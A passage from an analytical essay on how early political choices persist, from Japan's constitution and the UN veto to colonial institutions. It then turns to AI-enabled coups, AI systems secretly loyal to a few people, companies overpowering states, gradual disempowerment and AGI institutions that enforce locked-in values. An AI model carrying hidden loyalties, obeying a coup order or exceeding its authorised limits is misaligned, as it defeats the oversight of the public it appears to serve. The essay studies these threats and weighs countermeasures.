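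Reinterpretation reduced the pressure further. *Repensar la Constitución de Japón*, the Spanish version of Sakaiya's article on Article 9, describes how governments created the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, sent them abroad in the 1990s and in 2014 claimed a limited right to defend allies. Each step met strong opposition or doubt, but the public came to accept it after it took effect. The constitutional scholar Kobayashi Naoki warned in 1968 that the wording might survive while the substance changed.

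The effort to amend Japan's constitution is further along in 2026 than it has been for years. The LDP won two-thirds of the lower house by itself in February, and Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wants a proposal "in sight" by the party's convention in February 2027, according to Japan Today. But her coalition has no majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the current wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, whereas the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on war potential and provide for a national defence force.

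On 4 November a lawmaker from Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) told the upper house's constitutional commission that it was "extremely abnormal" that voters had never had a say on whether the constitution needed revising. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026) reports that members of two opposition parties objected.

Only 1% of voters named the constitution as their top priority in a survey this spring, though 60% in another poll supported adding the Self-Defense Forces to it, as Sakaiya notes. The LDP's version could therefore win a referendum if it reached one, and the upper house looks like the bigger obstacle. Passing it would end the eighty-year record without an amendment but might change little about what Japan's forces do, since it would mostly codify existing practice.

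### The Security Council veto

The veto in the United Nations Security Council has lasted for a different reason than Japan's constitution. The American, British and Soviet governments settled the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any of the council's five permanent members can block a substantive decision by voting against it. China and France hold the other two permanent seats.

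Smaller countries, led by Australia, tried to limit the veto when 50 governments met in San Francisco that spring. The great powers made clear that there would be no organisation without it. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates to show them what voting down the veto would do.

Article 108 then protects the arrangement by requiring that any amendment win the votes of two-thirds of the members and ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members. Abolishing the veto therefore requires the consent of every government that would lose it. The calculation with five bodies and a probability of 0.7 is far too optimistic here, because all five have the same reason to refuse.

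Members have amended other parts of the Charter. In the 1960s they enlarged the council from 11 seats to 15 but left the veto intact. As a concession, the Charter also provided that after ten years members would consider whether to hold a conference to review it. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it never has. A promise to reconsider a rule does little to make it easier to change if the people who benefit from the rule can still block any amendment.

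The leaders' personal influence is harder to show. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had wide discretion over details, such as whether a permanent member could veto mere discussion. The veto their governments chose has lasted more than eighty years, but other leaders in the same offices would probably have chosen much the same one. Another American president would almost certainly have insisted on some veto, because the Senate might otherwise have rejected the Charter, and no Soviet leader would have joined a council that could outvote him.

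### Rules with an end date

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This reverses the effect of a veto. Suppose five bodies must all agree to any repeal or renewal, and each agrees with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A permanent law then has an 83% chance of surviving an attempt to repeal it, while a temporary law has a 17% chance of being renewed.

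Legislators often renew laws that were written to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 began as a six-month emergency measure, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for more than 25 years. British income tax has technically been temporary since 1842 and still expires every April unless Parliament imposes it again. But Congress let its ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, and the last temporary surveillance powers from the Patriot Act expired in 2020.

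These well-known cases aren't a representative sample, so they don't give a reliable renewal rate. But if legislators vote on a temporary law every five years, with a 90% chance of renewing it each time, the law has a better than even chance of lasting 30 years, which is longer than the typical constitution lasts. Its chance of surviving the vote at 35 years is slightly worse than even.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany were among those unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently under untested rules. At the end of the 25 years, a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to end it immediately.

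In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons received a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Some of these countries had wanted a series of fixed terms, which would have given them regular opportunities to bargain. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist.

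A simple majority could make the treaty permanent, but making it temporary again would require an amendment, which needs a majority that includes all five recognised nuclear powers. Whoever designs a trial period should therefore also decide how hard it will be to make the rule permanent.

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, began in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States held 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions needed more than a simple majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that the Americans got a quick and favourable deal by promising to negotiate a definitive one later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969. Negotiations on the definitive agreements began that year. The agreements took effect in 1973 and capped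 any member's votes at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had weakened its position.

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. It argues that Intelsat fits better than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends a project with an effective monopoly on developing AGI, safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship, and as few permanent decisions as possible. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* explains more fully why the arrangement should be temporary. If the first AGI project became powerful enough to be a world government in practice, its internal rules would become the world's constitution, even though no one had chosen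 them for that purpose.

Renegotiation might be harder with AGI than it was with Intelsat. The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat partly because it still needed other countries, whose telephone networks and ground stations made the satellites useful. A country that controlled AGI might need its partners much less by the time the interim agreement ended, and could then refuse to renegotiate. To prevent this, the partners would have to keep some power throughout, such as control of essential chips or data centres. Intelsat also took nine years to move from its interim agreement to its definitive one, which would be far too long if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade.

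### The value of waiting

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to deciding whether to develop wild land, which is hard to restore afterwards. The same reasoning applies to making a rule permanent.

Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being harmful, and that people will find out which after one period. A good rule brings 10 units of benefit in the first period and 90 afterwards. A harmful one does 10 units of harm in the first period and 90 afterwards.

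| Choice | If the rule is good | If the rule is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it permanently now | +100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait one period, then decide | +90 | 0 | 54 |
| Adopt it now and repeal it if harmful | +100 | −10 | 56 |

In this example, waiting gives up 10 units of benefit if the rule is good but avoids a loss of 100 if it is harmful. Permanent adoption therefore beats waiting only if the chance that the rule is good exceeds 91%. A rule that people can repeal is slightly better than waiting, because they get the early benefit and can still end the rule if it proves harmful. This is an argument for sunset clauses and interim agreements.

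The case for waiting is weaker when a rival may act first. Say there is a chance q that during the first period someone else imposes a harmful rule permanently, which then costs 90 units. Waiting is now worth

54 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 54 − 144q.

This falls below 20, the value of adopting the rule permanently now, once q exceeds about 24%. The comparison assumes acting first would keep the rival out. A repealable rule would be better still, but only if the rival couldn't repeal it.

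Someone who would gain from acting first has a motive to exaggerate the risk that a rival will impose a permanent arrangement before them. If two governments each suspect the other of planning one, both may rush to impose their own, though both would have preferred to wait. An agreement that lets each check on the other would lower this risk for both.

Waiting also has option value only if someone learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A government that delays writing any rules for AI loses options if companies and customers come to depend on the practices that develop without rules.

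### Whether to entrench good rules now

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to remove than to keep. Thomas Jefferson opposed entrenching constitutions. As Zachary Elkins explained to the Illinois News Bureau, Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living and that constitutions should expire often. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that every law should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that a government that expired so regularly would never earn people's respect, and that there might be a dangerous gap before the next one.

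Some early choices support Jefferson's view. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, which gave one of its worst provisions its strongest protection. Norway's 1814 constitution excluded Jews, but that clause could be amended, and parliament removed it 37 years later. People confident enough to entrench a moral view may be as wrong as these drafters were.

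However, Jefferson's argument assumes that if past generations don't bind the living, the living will govern themselves. One person or a small group might rule them instead. Basic rights and limits on power protect later people's ability to make their own choices, but people may be able to agree on these protections only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. A company or government that expects to lose a race for AGI has strong reason to accept limits on the winner, but much less reason to accept them if it wins.

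According to *AGI and Lock-in*, stable institutions could pose an existential risk if they implemented badly chosen and inflexible values, but some kinds of stability may be crucial if liberal democracy is to survive in the long run. The paper's examples of goals an institution could preserve include making future decisions democratically, which fixes a procedure but leaves the results open.

Entrenching only procedures is an attractive compromise, but it still requires moral choices. Someone has to decide who gets a vote, and possibly whether any AI systems do. A procedure that leaves later people free to choose also allows them to do terrible things. Anyone mainly worried about torture or slavery on a vast scale will want to prohibit those outcomes directly, even if that somewhat limits the freedom of later majorities.

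Strong wording alone is also probably not enough to make a rule last. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy, and it is still in force. Tunisia's 2014 constitution gave several provisions similar protection, as Ginsburg and Melton noted at the time, but President Kais Saied suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution in 2022. Germany had strong courts and parties that supported its constitution, while many Tunisians had lost faith in the parties that wrote theirs.

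The strongest candidates for entrenchment are rules that stop anyone from becoming impossible to remove from power, such as regular elections, term limits and divided control of the armed forces. People have long experience with these rules, so the chance that they are good may well exceed the 91% in the example, and they make other mistakes easier to correct. Technical standards for AI, the ownership of models and the division of votes in an international project are much weaker candidates, because people are still learning what works. AI companies have already revised some of their charters within a few years of writing them.

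So far, people have been able to discard a badly entrenched text, as they have done with most constitutions. If AI systems enforced the text, people might no longer be able to discard it, and a mistake in it would be much more serious.

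## How those who gain from an arrangement keep it in place

The Dominican Republic remained authoritarian under most of its 29 constitutions. A new constitution changes who has the right to decide, but the same families may still own the land, command the soldiers and pay the politicians. They can use these advantages to get the rules they want.

### The loop between power and institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish de jure political power, which comes from rules such as a right to vote or veto, from de facto political power, which comes from money, weapons and organisation. People use both to choose a society's economic rules, such as who may own land, and its political rules for the next period. The economic rules affect who gets rich, and the rich have more de facto power the next time someone proposes a change. An early distribution of power can therefore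 persist even though every generation can change the rules.

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a reform that gives citizens more de jure power. The elite responds by investing more in de facto power, which can partly or fully offset the reform's effect.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Say landowners gain 10 units if they get to decide economic policy. They can buy influence, through lobbying, bribes or hired force, at a price of 1 per unit. Citizens' strength varies from year to year around an average of 1, in such a way that landowners with x units of influence prevail with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ. They keep buying until another unit of influence is worth exactly what it costs:

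10 × e⁻ˣ = 1, so x = ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

Suppose landowners buy 2.3 units of influence, which gives them control 90% of the time. If a reform then gives citizens the vote and adds 2 units to the citizens' strength, the landowners buy 4.3 units and still prevail 90% of the time. They are 2 units poorer, but policy is the same as before. Only a reform worth more than 6.7 units would change policy, because the landowners would then have to spend more than they could expect to gain.

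If political rules are harder to change than economic ones, the model can produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call a captured democracy, in which elections continue but the government chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

The working-paper version, *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, illustrates these ideas with the American South, Latin America and Liberia. After the Civil War the United States abolished slavery and gave Black men the vote, but the planters mostly kept their land. The historian Jonathan Wiener found that 18 of the 25 largest landowners in five Alabama counties in 1870 came from families that had been in the elite in 1860. White Southerners used violence to keep Black voters away from the polls, and later used poll taxes and literacy tests to remove them from the rolls. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000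 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

The elite's money and force may not fully offset democracy. If democracy itself limits how the elite can use them, a country that is democratic now is more likely to be democratic in the next period than one that is not. In the South, the federal government eventually imposed the limit. After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, federal officials could register voters whom local officials had turned away.

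### Evidence from colonial rule

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson looked for effects of early institutions that lasted centuries. Rich countries can afford better courts, so comparing countries with good and bad institutions wouldn't show whether the institutions had caused the wealth. They needed something that had affected early institutions and that affected income today only through them.

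"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies to estimate how colonial institutions affected later incomes. Where Europeans could survive, they settled and demanded the legal protections they had at home. Where they died quickly, colonial powers set up small administrations to extract wealth. Annual deaths per 1,000 soldiers ranged from under 9 in New Zealand to about 2,000 in Nigeria. The Nigerian figure exceeds 1,000 because the army kept replacing soldiers who died.

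Among 64 former colonies, those with higher settler mortality had weaker protection against expropriation in 1985–95, measured on a ten-point scale. Economists used only the differences in protection that settler mortality predicted, and estimated that each extra point made a country about two and a half times as rich.

David Albouy objected in 2012 that only 28 of the 64 countries had mortality rates of their own. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had assigned each of the other 36 a rate from a country they judged to have similar diseases. They had also mixed rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died much more often. When Albouy removed the borrowed rates and adjusted for the different sources, mortality no longer predicted institutions well enough to support the conclusion. The three economists replied that he had discarded more than half of their data without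 good reason, and that their result held when they capped the most extreme death rates.

Even if the mortality data are sound, the settlers' laws may not have caused the later wealth. Edward Glaeser and three colleagues argued in 2004 that settlers also brought education, which could explain the wealth just as well.

The study would be evidence for endurance, the third link in the chain, but not for the influence of particular people. Its method requires that disease, not each governor's personality, caused the differences it uses, so it leaves out any independent effect the governors may have had.

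Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies a case that comes closer to one official's decision. In 1573 the Spanish viceroy Francisco de Toledo set up the mita, a system that forced more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Spain abolished it in 1812. Dell compared places just inside and just outside the old boundary, along a stretch where the land and people had been similar before the mita. Around 2001, households inside consumed about 25% less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

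Nobody had defended the mita for almost 190 years. Dell argues that its effects lasted because Spain kept large landowners out of the mita districts so that they wouldn't compete with the mines for workers. Outside those districts, landowners had secure titles and pressed the government for roads. People inside them still have fewer roads and are more likely to be subsistence farmers. The effects of an arrangement can therefore last long after those who gained from it are gone, and in this case the places with a powerful landed elite did better.

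Toledo's personal contribution is uncertain. The Crown wanted silver, and the Incas had already used compulsory labour, so another viceroy would probably have forced people into the mines too. Officials chose communities mainly by altitude and distance from the mines, so even the boundary might have been much the same.

### Whether these effects are real

The economist Morgan Kelly has a more general doubt about this kind of research, which is that neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, crops, language and income. Data from a hundred districts therefore provide much less information than a hundred independent observations would.

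In an extreme case, 100 districts form ten blocks and all the districts in a block are identical, so there are really only ten observations. Suppose these ten show a link between an old institution and modern income that chance alone would produce about a third of the time (a t statistic of 1). A researcher who treats the districts as 100 separate observations gets a t statistic of 3.5, which chance should produce less than once in 1,000 tries.

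*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) replaced the historical variable in 27 studies from leading journals with spatial noise, meaning random numbers that are similar in nearby places. For most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) added simple controls for geographical trends to about 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Studies with more sophisticated designs did no better than simple ones.

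Defenders of persistence research can reply that a random pattern will sometimes fit the data better than a real cause does. Controls for geography can also remove a real effect, because institutions spread from place to place. Some studies also have evidence besides the statistics. In Peru, for example, archives record who held land and where, so the explanation doesn't depend only on a correlation across a boundary.

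These are fair points, but the original results are still less precise than they first seemed. The mita probably did some lasting harm, but the 25% figure deserves much less confidence, as does any general claim that early institutions normally determine incomes centuries later. Journals are also more likely to publish striking results, so early choices whose effects vanished are probably under-represented.

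### What rulers need from other people

According to *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Acemoglu's work, he and his colleagues see political change as a bargain between elites and citizens in which credible threats matter. Citizens can strike, riot or refuse to pay taxes, and soldiers can refuse to shoot.

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. But a refusal works only if the rulers can't find someone else to carry out the order. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership used other commanders.

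Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each would do so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model commanded all 20 units instead, they would probably all obey or all refuse. The chance of success could then be close to 90%, or close to zero if the developer had trained the model to refuse such orders. Whoever trained the model would therefore make a decision that thousands of soldiers used to make.

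Governments also depend on workers for revenue. Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect its revenue from a few companies and would have less reason to keep workers content.

States that live off oil are a partial precedent for governments that don't depend on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil states tended to be less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found no evidence that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. An existing democracy may therefore survive if its government stops depending on taxpayers, though every oil state has still needed workers, officials and soldiers.

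AI could make influence cheaper. In the landowner example, if the price of influence fell from 1 to 0.1 while citizens became no stronger, the landowners would keep control in about 99% of periods instead of 90%, and a reform would have to be worth more than 94 units, instead of 6.7, to make them give up. But if AI also made citizens ten times as strong, the landowners' chance would return to 90%. The danger therefore depends on whether the people who already have power get much better AI than everyone else.

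### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They mean systems, not yet built, that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a takeover.

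An AI workforce could be loyal to one office-holder instead of to the law. A head of state might push for military systems that put his or her commands first, and competition with other countries could lead an army to adopt them before anyone had built proper safeguards. Officials and police matter as well as soldiers, because a government can gradually disable its opponents through surveillance and censorship without using the army. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI workers to make strikes ineffective, and even to replace the people who had supported the takeover.

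An AI system might also be secretly loyal to a few people while appearing to serve the public. Davidson and colleagues think leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest danger of this, especially if they have already replaced the employees who might have noticed the tampering. One generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next, so the effects of a single early act of tampering could last long after the person responsible had left office.

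Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They would not need to make the systems specially loyal to them, because nobody else could match the plans, persuasion or cyberattacks that the systems made possible.

As countermeasures, the paper recommends that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several groups of stakeholders. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

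Buying AI systems from several suppliers restores some of the independence lost when every system is a copy of the same one. If a coup needed systems from all three of a government's suppliers, and each supplier's systems had an independent 10% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%. But companies that copy each other's methods could share a weakness, and a president with authority over all three suppliers might not need a hidden loyalty.

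Rules against misuse also require someone to decide what counts as misuse. Forethought's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, published in October 2026, describes a hypothetical general who tells the AI coordinating his autonomous forces that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to secure the capital. An AI that always obeys its commander would take part in a coup, but if it refuses whenever it thinks an order is unlawful, elected leaders have to rely on its judgement in a real emergency. Requiring confirmation from people in more than one branch of government would help here, but it would be slower and would fail if those people colluded.

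Sharing powerful models is also risky, since every additional user might misuse them or let someone steal them. One compromise is to give access to legislatures, courts and inspectors without releasing the models to the public. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers, favours access for several branches of government, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with her.

The argument about loyal AI also assumes that developers can make AI loyal. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and a would-be dictator would have to worry about the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that companies can't control their AI today. He argues in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that even if they learned to, their systems would obey "a tiny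 handful of people". Progress on alignment would therefore make accidental disaster less likely but a deliberate takeover more practical, unless developers also settled whom the systems should obey.

### An estimate of 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026), nonplus, a contributor to Forethought's newsletter, put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That would be a drastic change. More than two billion people now live in electoral democracies, and no company earns even 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

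The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Anyone who doubts these assumptions should lower the figure. For example, someone who gives superintelligence this century a 70% chance, and alignment a 60% chance if it arrives, would put the chance of reaching this outcome by these routes at

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10.

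More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, an elected head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could notice the threat and step in.

The ranges around these figures are wide, and nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a question into routes helps a forecaster notice possibilities, but it doesn't supply data. If the estimate for every route were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total would be about 12% or 46%.

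Tom Davidson has given a lower figure of about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the description of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The two numbers don't really conflict, because his is for AI-enabled coups over a much shorter period, and an autocracy could overtake the democracies without staging a coup anywhere.

The division between governments and companies is probably more useful than the total. If it is roughly right, Trump and Xi deserve more attention than any company head, although much of the public argument has been about the companies. The 23% also isn't the chance of a permanent tyranny, because some of those 25 people might restore elections if they gained control.

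### Whether a company could overpower a state

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, takes the danger from companies more seriously. The leading companies are within a few months of each other, so none has much power over the rest. She argues this could change quickly if AI took over AI research. At ten times today's speed, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's speed, roughly the gap between the best models of early 2024 and those of autumn 2026.

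Police and armies would increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's systems were far ahead of the rest, the government might have to rely on that company for protection against that same company's AI. The company could sell the government systems loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

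A formal model gives some support to the idea that a big enough lead can last. In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, Papazyan (2025) studies groups whose members compete to build up power. The model assumes that each additional unit of power is harder to gain than the last, and that success depends on the difference in strength between rivals. When one member is much stronger than the others, the others have little incentive to accumulate power, and the increasing difficulty of gaining it stops them from catching up.

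In a common model of such contests, a competitor who is d units behind wins with probability 1 / (1 + eᵈ). Gaining one unit raises a competitor's chance of winning from 50% to 73% if they are level with their rival, but only from about 2% to 5% if they are four units behind, which may not be worth the effort. This would make the first months of an intelligence explosion unusually important, because rivals might still think it worthwhile to compete then but not later.

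Governments could also respond by partly or fully nationalising an AI company. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thought this much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Most of the company's offices, staff and data centres are within reach of the government's police. To overpower the state, the company would have to gain a decisive advantage before officials understood what was happening, or persuade them not to act.

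Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies to the British East India Company in a Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. The company ruled much of India for more than a century. It collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or received money from it. Britain nationalised it after the Indian uprising of 1857.

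This example supports both sides. The state eventually won, partly because the company's directors and owners were in London while its soldiers were in India. But the company's wealth gave it friends in Parliament, and the government took full control only after a disaster. A similar delay would matter far more if a company's power were growing as fast as Cotra fears.

She suggests requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this training. A third party would need to verify both. Keeping several companies evenly matched would be another safeguard, but a closer race would leave each less time for safety work.

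### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. They think that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human work and judgement to function. If AI supplied both more cheaply, these institutions would become less tied to human interests. This could happen without a sudden breakthrough in AI or hostile AI systems.

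A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower and more expensive than its competitors. Suppose firms run entirely by AI start with 10% of a market and grow 25% faster each year than firms run by people. After 20 years they have 91% of it, even if no human-run firm changes its policy. Investors can produce this outcome without intending it, just by putting money into the firms with the best returns.

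Governments face similar pressure to adopt AI, because a state that uses it for its army and administration may outcompete one that waits for human officials. A state whose revenue comes from automated companies also has less need to listen to voters. Culture could change in the same way as people spend more time with AI-generated entertainment, advice and companionship. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can lobby against regulation, and voters who get their news from AI may not notice.

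If this account is right, the personalities of today's decision-makers matter much less than the first part of this section suggests. Replacing Altman or Pichai with someone more cautious would mainly help competitors. A ruler who had seized power might still have to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with other countries. Some people would profit at each stage, but none of them would necessarily keep the power that everyone else lost.

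Competition doesn't remove all responsibility. A firm can't safely slow down alone, but a government can impose the same rule on every firm, as Sweden did with its drivers when it switched to driving on the right. An agreement between the United States and China could do this for most of the leading developers. The few people able to arrange one might greatly influence the outcome by failing to act. It matters who they are if another president would have tried to reach an agreement.

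Critics also question the mechanism, because people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and so could tax AI firms or forbid certain uses. If alignment worked, people could also ask AI advisers to warn them that they were losing influence. Supporters of Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about elections with the landowner example, in which citizens have the vote and the elite spends more to offset it. Good advice may not solve the problem either, because an honest adviser could tell every business owner that collective automation was dangerous and still recommend automating, since the others were going to.

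Jedlička criticises these scenarios for leaving out social conflict and choice. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both rely on uninterrupted technological progress. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against that assumption, though they lasted only weeks and other companies kept releasing models. A backlash from people who lost their jobs could interrupt progress for longer, particularly if it came while employers and armies still needed people.

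Gradual and deliberate concentration of power could also happen together. A government that automated its army for ordinary military reasons would remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, even if nobody had planned one, and a less scrupulous leader might later take advantage of this. Laws against seizing power would then rely on enforcement by people whose cooperation the leader no longer needed, so any requirement for human consent would have to be in place before the army stopped relying on human soldiers.

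## How AI systems could enforce an early choice

Every political arrangement so far has needed people to run it, and people die, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a powerful enough group could end that dependence by building an AGI-based institution, in which AI systems do all the essential work, including enforcement. The group would have to do four things:

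1. store a detailed specification of its values
2. build AI systems that pursue those values
3. stop the systems' values from drifting as they learn
4. give the institution so much power that nobody else can disrupt it

The institution could enforce almost any values. It might guarantee elections, ban a class of weapons, protect a religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. They don't claim such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because developing AI that is stable enough might take longer.

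### Storing the values

A written text records very little of what its writers thought, so nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a computer simulation of a human brain or an AI that had talked through many difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution could start up the stored mind and ask it.

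Digital data also needn't decay, because a computer can keep several copies, compare them, and correct any that disagree with the majority. If the copies are in many places, a fire or an earthquake can't destroy them all. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or about one every million years at that rate. Finnveden and colleagues think a well-prepared AI civilisation would survive most of these. The pathogens that cause pandemics don't infect computers, and nuclear power could keep the machines running if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked out the sun.

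### Building AI that pursues them

The paper acknowledges that alignment is unsolved but argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people. It could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban rival systems, and its engineers could then spend years studying each design. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly either. Someone who cares about the distant future might prefer an AI that mostly shares their values to a long line of human successors whose values each differ a little from the last.

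This argument is somewhat circular. Alignment is easier if the institution is already dominant, but its dominance is supposed to come partly from having unlimited numbers of aligned AI systems. An alliance of most of the world's major powers could avoid this by becoming dominant through conventional means and then taking its time on alignment. A company or country in a close race would have to solve alignment before becoming dominant, when the problem is harder.

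### Preventing drift

Error correction protects an AI's stored data, but it doesn't protect the AI's values from changing if it has to keep learning about the world. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can change those values, and the same may be true of AI.

The simplest remedy for drift is to reset each system often to a state the institution has already tested. For an important decision, the institution could start an unaltered copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also present the arguments to several copies in different orders, to check that the order doesn't affect the answer. Systems that have to learn a lot for their work would have supervisors that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to drift.

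Finally, copies could vote. Suppose five copies judge a case and each gets it wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. A wrong majority needs at least three errors, so its probability is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. An institution that made one such decision a day would get one wrong about every 280 years. With eleven copies, it would get one wrong about every six million years.

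If the copies all make the same mistakes, however, five are no more reliable than one, and the majority is wrong 1% of the time. Even if only a tenth of each copy's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and adding more copies barely helps. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share mistakes, so *AGI and Lock-in* recommends using majority votes only to guard against drift that is effectively random.

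If all the copies shared a flaw, the institution would have to find the cause and change the design. If that failed, it could keep its systems away from the information or arguments that caused the problem. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that its systems never faced a situation the founders hadn't considered. That would make drift much less likely, but a civilisation that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable.

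### Preventing disruption

An institution with uncontested military and economic power could have more loyal AI systems than there are people, and could use them to watch anyone who might threaten it. Eight Nvidia A100 chips together probably have at least as much computing power as a human brain, and in 2022 they cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, assigning a human-level AI to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output at the time. If computing became ten times cheaper every decade, the cost would fall to about $7 trillion a year after twenty years.

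Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from settling parts of space beyond its control. They are most uncertain about hacking, since an attack on a highly centralised world might do damage that a decentralised one would avoid.

Four things have commonly ended or changed governments in the past, and the argument has an answer to each.

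| Cause of change | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or foreign influence | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | Dominance, because no rival state would remain |
| Death and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of communist parties in the Soviet Union and China | Stored values, and AI systems that don't age |
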